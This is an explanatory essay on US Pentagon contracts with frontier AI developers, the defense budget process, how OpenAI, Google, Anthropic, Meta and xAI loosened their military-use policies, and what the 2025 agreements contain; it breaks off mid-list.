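# Defense contracts with frontier AI developers and the constituencies they create

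## What is a defense constituency, and why could one matter for AI?

A defense constituency consists of the people and organisations whose income, budget or career depends on a military program and who can act politically to keep it. It usually includes the firm that builds a weapon, the officers who run the program and the members of Congress whose voters work in the factory. In 1961 President Dwight Eisenhower warned of the wider alliance, which he called the "military-industrial complex", and writers on defense have since used the idea to explain why some weapons programs continue after the reasons for them no longer apply.

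Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, had little direct military business before 2024. In the summer of 2025, according to DefenseScoop, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to it under either name.

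Suppose that a US government decided, alone or together with China, to halt the training of more capable models for some years. Some people in the defense world would lose by it. A sales team that had promised the Pentagon a better model by spring would lose a lot, and an officer whose job is installing each new release would lose that job, or at least the interesting part of it. A supply clerk who drafts documents with a chatbot would lose nothing, because the existing chatbot would still work. If enough people who would lose from a halt exist and can act together, a government that wanted one would have to overcome their opposition first.

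In this debate, scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. A halt means a stop or long pause in training more capable models, whether governments impose it or developers agree to it. A halt need not prevent people from using existing models.

One detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip), and check compliance by tracking AI chips. It would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The treaty is meant to do this while "preserving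 access to current, safe AI applications". According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatory governments would renounce superintelligence themselves and forbid companies to build it, so a Pentagon laboratory would have to stop work on it too.

### How defense money moves

A program needs continued funding to keep a constituency, and the Pentagon cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. Agencies send their funding requests to the White House budget office, which usually settles disputes by late December. The President then submits a budget to Congress by early February for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). A Pentagon office that wants new money in October 2027 therefore needs executive branch approval by about late December 2026.

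Congress handles the request in two separate laws. The annual defense authorization act sets policy and authorizes sums but provides no money. It is still a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act, and fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with one.

Congress provides the money through appropriations. Defense subcommittees in the House and the Senate draft the bill, and any member of Congress may ask them for more or less for a particular program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations. These requests are an obvious place for a constituency to apply pressure. Since 1977, Congress has passed every regular appropriations bill on time for only three fiscal years. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which typically holds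 agencies at the previous year's amounts. That favours programs already in the budget.

Officials can create an obligation only after Congress appropriates money. The Congressional Budget Office defines an obligation as "a legally binding commitment". Signing a contract to buy equipment creates one. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has appropriated, and money they don't commit in time, usually within one or several years, lapses.

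A contract's ceiling, the figure reported in headlines, is the most the government may pay under it. Congress has not voted to fund the full amount. When the U.S. Army (2026) announced a ten-year contract of up to $20 billion with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, it described the figure as "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The contract also replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions, so part of the $20 billion may be business Anduril would have had anyway.

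A contract's ceiling can be far higher than what the government ends up spending. In March 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production agreement for augmented-reality headsets with a ceiling of $21.88 billion (Breaking Defense, 2021). Soldiers complained of headaches and neck strain. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* reports that the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the whole program by the time it gave up on the headset, and that nearly 10,000 units were on their way to storage. Measuring Microsoft's stake by the ceiling would have overstated it about twelvefold.

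The gap between the announced and obligated amounts is even wider so far for OpenAI's 2025 award. The Pentagon announced $200 million and obligated just under $2 million at signing (Breaking Defense, 2025). By the end of March 2026, the obligated amount listed on HigherGov, a database of procurement records, had risen by only one dollar, although the contract's end date had moved a year later, to June 2027. This figure may understate what the Pentagon pays OpenAI, since officials can also buy through other contracts, and public records of this type of deal are patchy.

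A defense program's survival also depends on the kind of money that funds it. Almost all defense spending is discretionary, which means that Congress votes on it every year. Congress can also provide one-time mandatory funding through reconciliation, a separate procedure that limits debate in the Senate. In the AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth counted on funds from the 2025 reconciliation law, the One Big Beautiful Bill, to speed up adoption. One-time funding can start a program quickly, but once it runs out, the program needs a place in the annual budget to continue.

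### From a contract to political pressure

The worry about AI contracts rests on a chain of events, and the chain can break at each step.

To create a constituency, a contract has to lead to a budget line. Many technology deals begin as prototypes under other transaction agreements, flexible contracts exempt from most federal procurement rules, and many prototypes never go further. People in the field call the gap between a successful prototype and steady orders the Valley of Death. Congress narrowed that gap in the defense authorization act for 2016, which let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production without another competition, as Bernice Yeung recounts in *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A prototype that crosses the gap can become a program of record, with its own continuing line in the defense budget. The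 software company Palantir's Maven targeting system has done so, but most deals have not. In fiscal 2024, the Pentagon awarded about $2.2 billion for follow-on production under other transaction agreements, compared with more than $18 billion for all such agreements.

The budget line then has to support an office and staff. Hegseth's memorandum shows how quickly a department can create posts. He ordered seven flagship AI projects, each under a single leader who reports progress every month, and told every service chief and combatant commander to name an "AI Integration Lead" within 30 days. He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which signed the 2025 awards, to measure how much people use AI systems and to base future funding mainly on those figures. Commanders who run exercises without meaningful AI face a review of their funding. All of these people now have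 a professional reason to want AI to succeed in the military. But a later secretary could abolish these posts with another memorandum, so they are weaker than an office with a legal mandate and its own budget.

Next, firms and careers have to come to depend on the money. Dependence is greater when a larger share of a firm's income, or of a person's career prospects, would disappear if the program ended. A contract of $50 million a year could keep a start-up alive but would barely affect Google's finances. Palantir is the clearest case of dependence, since a surge in military work helped it become profitable in 2022.

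Last, those who depend on the program have to put political pressure on the government not to stop it. They can hire lobbyists, give to campaigns, point to jobs in a district, or move into government themselves. Yeung's team examined nine AI firms that have Pentagon business or large stakes in firms that do, and found that their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The five largest arms makers spend far more. The figure also covers all defense lobbying, so some of it may concern issues such as faster procurement rather than a halt.

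Four tests follow from this chain, and they apply to any program:

1. Recurring money: does the program have a line that Congress renews each year, with real obligations under it? Ceilings and one-time sums do not count.
2. A permanent office: does a body with its own staff and budget exist to run the program, and would it survive a change of secretary?
3. People or firms that would lose: who would suffer a serious loss if the program stopped, after allowing for other work they could take up?
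4. An organised voice: do those people act together, through lobbyists, campaign money, trade groups or allies in Congress, to protect this program in particular?

The headset shows why the first two are not enough. The Army funded the program for years and paid for an office to manage it, but still dropped it. The Army also started a successor program, and in September 2025 Anduril announced that it would build a prototype. The original contractor lost its place, but the Army still wanted a digital headset, which suggests looking for constituencies around a military need as well as around a supplier.

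### A stake in using models and a stake in scaling them

Even a program that passed all four tests might not oppose a halt in AI development, because it could depend heavily on current models without needing future ones.

The largest military group with an interest in AI is the users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. It had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million when the department announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of their work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. If the Pentagon took the tools away, many of them would complain, and so would their commanders. But they would keep every tool they have under a halt of the kind MIRI proposes, so as users they have little to lose from it.

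People have a stake in scaling if their income or plans depend on the next model being better than the current one. Developers are the clearest case, since they raise money on the promise of more capable systems. It is less clear whether integrators, the contractors that build a developer's model into military systems, have such a stake. They are paid to fit models to data, weapons and procedures, and if models stopped improving for five years, that work might become more valuable, because it would be the main way left to get more out of them.

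The Pentagon is an intermediate case. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and ordered the CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which is to be a "primary procurement criterion". Read strictly, the rule only requires the department to keep up with the frontier, so if nobody released a better model, the department would comply by using the one it had. But the rule also creates staff, contracts and habits built around a steady flow of new releases, and Hegseth's reasoning for it counts against any pause. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and judged the risks of moving too slowly greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. An official who thinks this way would probably oppose a halt that bound only the United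 States. A verified halt that also bound China would answer part of the objection, but only for those who trusted the verification.

Military use of current models can also help developers keep scaling, because the companies that sell those models to the Pentagon are training the next ones. Their lobbyists can cite 1.7 million military users when they argue against a limit on training, even though the limit would not affect those users.

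### Warnings of a military-AI complex

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, warned of the danger in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024), before the 2025 contracts existed. He was responding to the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum on AI, which told agencies to help private developers obtain resources and talent and then to adopt their models for national security. He argued that because only a handful of companies can afford to train such models, faster procurement would entrench them. With ever-greater integration as the default, he argued, the government would come to rely on AI "working as intended, continuing to improve", and improving faster than its adversaries' AI.

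That last point concerns scaling directly. If the armed forces' own plans assume better models every year, the government has its own stake in scaling, even without lobbying. Frazier compares this to the government's reliance on Boeing, which held 3.3 percent of US defense contracts and was one of only three suppliers competing to launch national security satellites. When Boeing ran into trouble, Congress had to consider what to do if it went bankrupt. Frazier's argument was a forecast based on a policy document and Cold War history, not evidence that such reliance on AI developers had already formed.

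His remedies could both raise and lower resistance to a halt in AI training. He wanted more AI companies to compete for government work, which would weaken any one company's hold on the government but could also increase the number of firms with something to lose. He also wanted national security agencies to rely only on thoroughly vetted models, even if they were slightly less advanced. An armed force that did this would have much less reason to fear a halt.

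Roberto González, a San José State University professor who published a 2024 study of how large technology firms were changing the military-industrial complex, puts more weight on the money. He compares the boom in defense technology to the California Gold Rush, except that the gold comes from taxpayers. He told the Bulletin that many of the start-ups will fail, but total funding can keep growing as long as the public accepts a rising Pentagon budget. On this view, the interest in the budget as a whole matters most, and it can survive the collapse of any single program, as it did with the headset.

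AI's share of the Pentagon budget is still small. The nine firms in the Bulletin's analysis had a little over $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year, roughly 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. The people González compares to prospectors are also not necessarily attached to one kind of defense work. If a halt closed off larger models while the Pentagon went on paying for drones, software and the integration of existing AI, many of them could move to that work.

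## How did the developers' rules on military use change?

Until 2024, several developers ruled out some or all military work, at least on paper. OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their models, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic banned work on weapons and battlefield management. By February 2025, all four had dropped, narrowed or made exceptions to their rules.

Google's promise covered what Google itself would build. The other companies had usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a model. Customers who break these rules can lose access.

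### Google

Google's rule came out of a staff protest. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon program. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google insisted that its technology served only "non offensive purposes". The outcry still led Pichai to cancel a vacation to reassure staff, writes Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles a few days later, on 7 June, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

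In them Google listed four kinds of technology that it would not "design or deploy":

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The same text left Google free to work for the Pentagon, and named cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as military work it could still do. The weapons ban also depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", so Google had to judge for itself whether, for example, the principal purpose of software that sorts drone images is to injure people.

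On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with three broad tenets and deleted the list. In *Responsible AI*, the blog post that introduced the change, senior vice president James Manyika and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that supports national security. They did not mention that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Hays notes that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly made a broader promise never to use the start-up's technology for military purposes.

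Google now judges for itself whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Its 2018 rules included a nearly identical test, but applied it only to the vague category of "overall harm" and banned weapons and abusive surveillance outright. Since 2025 the test has covered weapons and surveillance too. One of the four old limits survives in a softer form, as a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and Google's terms still forbid illegal uses.

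Two weeks later, three US senators wrote to Pichai to ask why Google had removed the limits and whether it was already developing anything that could be considered a weapon (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. The policy it posted that day still barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer included the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change. The changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025) describes the revision as an effort to be "clearer" and to give more guidance on particular services. Many readers probably learned of it two days later from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT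 for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told the outlet that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember. In a later email, Felix added that it also wanted to pursue national security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the statement in Army Technology, OpenAI was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this.

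OpenAI still barred all users, including armed forces, from using its products for weapons, injury to others or destruction of property. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development "narrowly defined". She thought this distinction made little sense, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes the command networks around it.

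By October 2025, OpenAI also barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review, a rule more specific than anything in the January 2024 wording that The Intercept quoted. OpenAI still decides what counts as "harm."

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade customers to design or use weapons, and to track or target people, which it took to include "battlefield management applications". It made no provision for exceptions, but it did not ban the armed forces from being customers. Under these rules, an army could have used Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise supply manuals, but an intelligence agency could not have used it to track a foreign agent.

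A clause added to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June, lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if "in Anthropic's judgment" the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. That month, Anthropic made two Claude models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud and described the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence campaigns, and giving early warning of military moves so that diplomats could try to prevent them. The bans on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed. The exceptions covered only models that Anthropic placed at AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale of how dangerous a model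 might be.

The public rules on weapons have since become more detailed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version current in November 2026, explicitly bans software for targeting and fire control. It also keeps the clause on government contracts word for word, so an outsider cannot tell from the public text what any one agency may do. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026 that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. The ban on battlefield management would seem to rule that out for an ordinary customer, but a contract may have allowed it.

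### Meta

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models if they accept its rules. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbade uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US arms export rules. This was the broadest ban of the four.

On 4 November 2024 Meta waived its ban on military use of Llama for US agencies working on defense and national security, and for the contractors supporting them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta extended the offer to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand), according to Deccan Herald.

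Zena Assaad of the Australian National University pointed out that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy (Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, issued in 2025, repeated the ban on military use, and its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* still contained the ban in August 2026. Meta therefore chooses who is exempt, and the ban still applies to everyone else. Clegg wrote that countries should use AI ethically and in line with international law, but he named no military use that remained off limits to the exempt users.

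### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less to undo. In xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective 2 January of that year, it stated its aim as maximising customers' control over how they use the service, so long as the use is legal, responsible and "safe for humanity". In the license for its Grok 2 model, xAI boils the policy down to complying with the law, not harming people or property, and respecting its guardrails. None of these mentions the military. The no-harm rule could in principle exclude weapons, but xAI is the one who interprets it. The company kept the same opening language in the current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which goes by a new corporate name.

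### The arguments for and against

The companies gave three main reasons for loosening their rules, and the reasons do not apply equally well to each company.

The most convincing reason is that the old bans were too broad. Read literally, Meta's policy stopped Oracle from using Llama to build a tool that condenses aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can find faults faster, one of Clegg's examples. OpenAI's DARPA project was also reasonable to allow. But this reason cannot explain Google's change, because Google had already solved the problem in 2018 by banning weapons and listing the harmless military work it would continue.

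The companies also pointed to defensive uses. Anthropic's example, early warning of military activity, is the clearest, and Clegg mentioned tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defenses. But Clegg also reported that Scale AI, a data company, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is hard to call purely defensive.

The broadest argument is that democracies should have the best tools. Hassabis and Manyika made it for Google, and Clegg added that some open model will become the world's standard and that it should be American. Meta had some evidence for its argument. Days before the company's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot on Llama 2 (GZERO Media). Meta replied that the Chinese government had no permission to use Llama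 for military purposes. A ban on a downloadable model restrains only those who choose to obey it, so Meta's rule was holding back Lockheed Martin more than the Chinese army. That is a good reason to let American agencies use Llama, but it doesn't explain why Google gave up its promise about surveillance that breaks international norms. A democracy could keep that promise and still lead in AI.

Critics argue that companies relax the limits they set for themselves when a valuable customer appears. Hays writes that developers were spending enormous sums on models and needed to show returns, and the Pentagon had money and an interest in AI. A former defense official told Hays that suppliers who try to stay away from lethal uses sometimes lose their concerns as the sums grow, because "once you get in, you want to expand". Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety then at the security firm Trail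 of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had moved from a clear prohibition to "flexibility and compliance with the law", and that a great deal of warfare is lawful. Khlaaf also worried that language models are too inaccurate for military operations and would add to civilian casualties. That objection concerns current models and does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

### Did the rules change before or after the deals?

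If the critics are right, there should have been an identifiable customer each time a company changed its rules. There was one every time a company loosened a rule, although none of the four had yet received one of the large Pentagon awards of 2025, and Meta did not receive one that year.

OpenAI changed its policy about a year and a half before its 2025 award, but after it had begun working with DARPA. Anthropic described its exceptions in the same announcement that opened Claude to the intelligence agencies. Meta's partners were already building on Llama when Clegg announced the waiver, and Lockheed Martin had already put it into its AI platform. Meta is unlikely to have arranged all this in the three days after the Reuters report, so the news from China may explain the timing or tone of the announcement, but probably not the decision. Google dropped its pledge five months before its award,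 and Hays had reported in November 2024 that defense agencies were testing Google's tools.

I read this as support for a moderate version of the critics' claim, that the companies loosened their rules to win or keep military business. At OpenAI and Meta, the work began before the rules allowed it. The companies' stated reasons may still have been sincere. OpenAI's first known project was cyber defense, the kind of work that a blunt ban would block by accident.

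OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules under President Biden, and Meta announced its waiver the day before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. Google revised its rules weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (Chen, Park and Pasternack, 2025) gives a common explanation, that technology companies' hesitancy changed after Trump's return to office, but this fits only Google's timing.

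Some limits held. Google did not renew its Maven contract in 2018, though only after its staff forced it to. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reports that law enforcement agencies complained in 2025 that Anthropic's ban on surveillance was getting in their way, and that the company kept the ban. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard, under which a supplier may not forbid any use that the law allows.

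The Google case suggests that such a limit lasts while the people who want it have influence over the company. In 2018 the pledge's constituency was engineers whom Google badly needed and who were willing to quit. Hays reports that layoffs after the pandemic discouraged employee protest, which gave employers more freedom to act. By 2025 that constituency had lost much of its power, though some staff still objected.

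### Why a developer can change its rules overnight

To repeal a federal law, both houses of Congress must vote and the President must sign, or Congress must override a veto. Opponents know that it is happening and have time to organise. A company writes its own usage policy, and customers agree to it when they buy the service. xAI's customer agreement binds them to the policy "as it may be updated from time to time". Customers might protest if the company tightened the rules, but they have no reason to object when it loosens them. The people whom the rules protected, such as those a military might watch or bomb, are not parties to the contract.

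Whether the public gets notice of a policy change depends largely on the company's habits. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on 15 August that took effect a month later, and described the policy as "a living document". OpenAI changed its policy in 2024 without announcing it. Exceptions made by contract can be even harder to see. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four developers, and many of the pages were heavily redacted.

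Two things slightly delay the effect of a change to a developer's usage policy. First, a government contract can fix the terms for its duration. Anthropic's July 2025 terms for US government buyers attach to each order the policies in effect when it starts, so a later edit to the website would probably not alter an existing deal. Second, many developers say they train their models to refuse requests that break their usage policies, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A model trained under an old rule may go on refusing until engineers adjust it.

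A voluntary halt would have the same weakness as these policies, since each developer could withdraw its promise as easily as Google withdrew its pledge on weapons. Developers would have more reason to do so once a large customer was waiting for the next model. Anyone who wanted to end a halt written into law or a treaty would at least have to do so in public.

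## What did the developers sign with defense and intelligence agencies?

The Pentagon's four awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in summer 2025 are the largest publicly known direct deals of 2024 and 2025. Smaller, less publicized work came before them, and some of it reached the agencies through cloud companies.

The intelligence agencies were early customers. Anthropic publicly made two Claude models available to them in June 2024, but it had worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and the government approved that service for use at the highest classification level some months before OpenAI won its own award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts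 for AI tools* (2025).

Both developers then made government versions of their products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, that June, according to R&D World. OpenAI also announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three US laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons.

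| Date | Developer | Customer | What it covers | Money made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2024 | OpenAI | DARPA | Tools to secure open-source software | None |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | US intelligence agencies | Two Claude models, through Amazon's cloud | None |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Government agencies | ChatGPT Gov | None |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Nuclear weapons laboratories | A reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer | None |
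| June 2025 | Anthropic | National security agencies | Claude Gov, for classified work | None |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI | CDAO | Prototypes for warfighting and office work | $200 million ceiling, $1,999,998 obligated |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic | CDAO | Same terms | Same figures |
| 14 July 2025 | Google | CDAO | Same terms | Same figures |
| 14 July 2025 | xAI | CDAO | Same terms | Same figures |
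| October 2025 | OpenAI | US Cyber Command | "AI platform training" | $3.5 million, all obligated |

The xAI row relies on an inference. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the fourth company as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and does not mention xAI. But CDAO (2025) named xAI as the fourth winner that same day, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed.

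The four companies offered different things. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, Google offered models and computing infrastructure, including systems that run disconnected from outside networks and are approved for Top Secret work. Anthropic emphasized working with Pentagon teams to tune its models' output on the department's data. OpenAI's examples ranged from health care for service members to cyber defense. xAI had the least government business to build on. According to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025), it announced its award together with a new division for government customers.

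The developers were also selling to the whole federal government that summer, at prices close to zero. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, got ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). xAI charged GSA customers $0.42 per organisation until March 2027 and provided engineers to help agencies set up Grok. These prices bring in little revenue, so the companies presumably want officials to get used to their products before prices rise. The Pentagon prototypes may have served a similar purpose.

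### How an other transaction agreement works

All four Pentagon awards are other transaction agreements, in which the parties write most of their own terms instof following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. Congress first gave DARPA the power to make these agreements in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Defense Department for research, prototypes and production.

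A typical deal starts when an agency describes a problem and companies respond with a short paper or presentation instead of a formal bid. The two sides then negotiate from what the Government Accountability Office's audit *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". The company then builds a prototype, which by law can be a new military application of a commercial product, such as a version of Claude or Gemini adapted for intelligence analysts.

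The procurement data list all four awards as competed, so a successful prototype can lead directly to production work, as described earlier. That eligibility could be worth more to a developer than the prototype money, since rivals might never get the chance to bid on the production work.

The case for these agreements is that they bring in firms that would otherwise stay away. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, emphasises that the lower barriers to entry appeal to companies that do not usually work for the military. Companies have told GAO that government accounting systems, slow awards and disputes over intellectual property put them off. Most prototype deals therefore need at least one "nontraditional" contractor. The label is not limited to start-ups, and GAO's list of the biggest recipients includes Microsoft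 as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion in four years.

The Pentagon's yearly commitments under these agreements grew about tenfold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for software projects, and in April President Trump ordered the department to prefer them more widely. The AI awards therefore followed the Pentagon's usual way of buying software rather than a special arrangement for AI companies.

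GAO mainly criticized the Pentagon for not knowing how often prototypes lead to production. The Pentagon records production agreements of the same type as the prototype agreements, but it has no systematic way to trace the ordinary contracts that also follow from prototypes. For ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined, officials planned to switch to an ordinary contract for production, partly because they wanted a better view of the contractor's costs. If the developers' prototypes follow that route, outsiders may struggle to connect the later contracts with the 2025 awards.

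### Why so little of it is public

Other transaction agreements are exempt from the usual rules on publication, competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service. They do not appear on USAspending.gov, where most people would look for a federal contract. The government records them in a separate procurement database, but in February 2026 it began redirecting that database's website to another site. Poulson reports that readers need an account to see the agreements there.

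OpenAI's agreement to work for Cyber Command dates from October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, an entry in a private database built on the official data, shows the full $3.5 million as obligated. That was the company's largest known payout from the federal government. Poulson found almost no public mention of the agreement until the following March, by which time reporters had written a great deal about OpenAI and the Pentagon.

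Ordinary contracts also create a public record when a losing bidder protests, because GAO hears the protest and publishes its reasons. GAO has decided that it generally cannot hear protests over other transaction agreements, except when the protester argues that the agency should not have used one. Federal law also exempts what a company submitted while seeking such an agreement from freedom-of-information requests for five years after the Pentagon receives it. Journalists can still request the signed agreement, as The Intercept did.

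Members of Congress see more than the public does, since the Pentagon sends the congressional appropriations committees quarterly reports on these agreements. Even so, Senator Elizabeth Warren had to write to Hegseth in September 2025 to ask what work xAI would do and whether officials had discussed the contract with Elon Musk while he worked for the government. A former Pentagon contracting official said the xAI deal "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Warren also worried that xAI could collect government data that would make it hard to replace. This is a more ordinary way for the government to become dependent on a company than lobbying, and it would work even if the contracts stayed small.

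### One percent of the ceiling

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives the exact figures for the gap in OpenAI's award described earlier. The agreement has "a value of $200,000,000", and the department obligated $1,999,998 at signing:

$$\frac{\$1{,}999{,}998}{\$200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.01 = 1\%$$

The July awards have the same figures, so the Pentagon had committed just under $8 million across the four companies, compared with headline amounts totaling $800 million.

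A small initial commitment is normal, however. The same June notice includes an Air Force contract for new cockpit electronics in training aircraft, with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and $8.8 million obligated, or 0.4 percent. A $467 million Navy contract started with nothing obligated because the Navy commits money with each order. By contrast, the Navy committed the full $28 million for an additional barge on the day it ordered it. A shipyard with full funding can start hiring, but 1 percent of a contract's ceiling mostly gives a software company a reason to keep talking to the customer.

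OpenAI's obligated total then stayed almost flat. HigherGov's record for Anthropic's award, *HQ08832590014*, last updated in August 2025, listed a maximum value of only $1,999,998, and the same figure appears for Google and AIQ Phase. One plausible explanation is that the Pentagon entered just the work it had ordered and would raise the limit by amendment if it wanted more. If so, the $200 million is closer to a statement of intent than to a contract price.

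The Pentagon paid from its 2025 research and development account, the normal source for a prototype. That does not guarantee any money for 2027. Cyber Command's $3.5 million award to OpenAI had a ceiling one fifty-seventh the size of the CDAO award's, but it committed about 75 percent more money.

The June notice also divides a $14 million research contract for quantum sensors by percentage among eleven places, from Charleston to Honolulu, while the AI work is "primarily" in the National Capital Region, around Washington. A member of Congress from South Carolina therefore has some reason to care whether the sensor contract survives. As the Pentagon describes the AI prototypes, it is hard to name a member from outside the Washington area whose constituents would lose jobs if the work stopped.

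### What the contract papers contain

For more than a year the public had little beyond these notices and the companies' own announcements. Anthropic confirmed that its agreement ran for two years with a $200 million ceiling, and *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) lists the same ceiling for Google's contract. In September 2026 The Intercept published an account of more than 400 pages of contract papers covering all four developers, which it had sued for with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

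The government handled the release carelessly. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents. A government lawyer confirmed that one amendment to OpenAI's contract was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI maintains that the amendment was a draft from the 2026 renegotiation and that the company had rejected the disputed wording. The dispute concerns that later amendment, not the 2025 terms common to all four companies.

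Under those common terms, the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" throughout the armed forces. The uses include warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The terms cover much more than the back-office work some of the companies had emphasised in public, and they let the Pentagon decide which prototypes it wants.

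The rest of the deal concerns what the two sides tell each other. All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon may give a developer:

- test data for military uses of AI
- briefings on military missions and threats, to inform what the company develops and releases
- the department's plans for adopting AI in future

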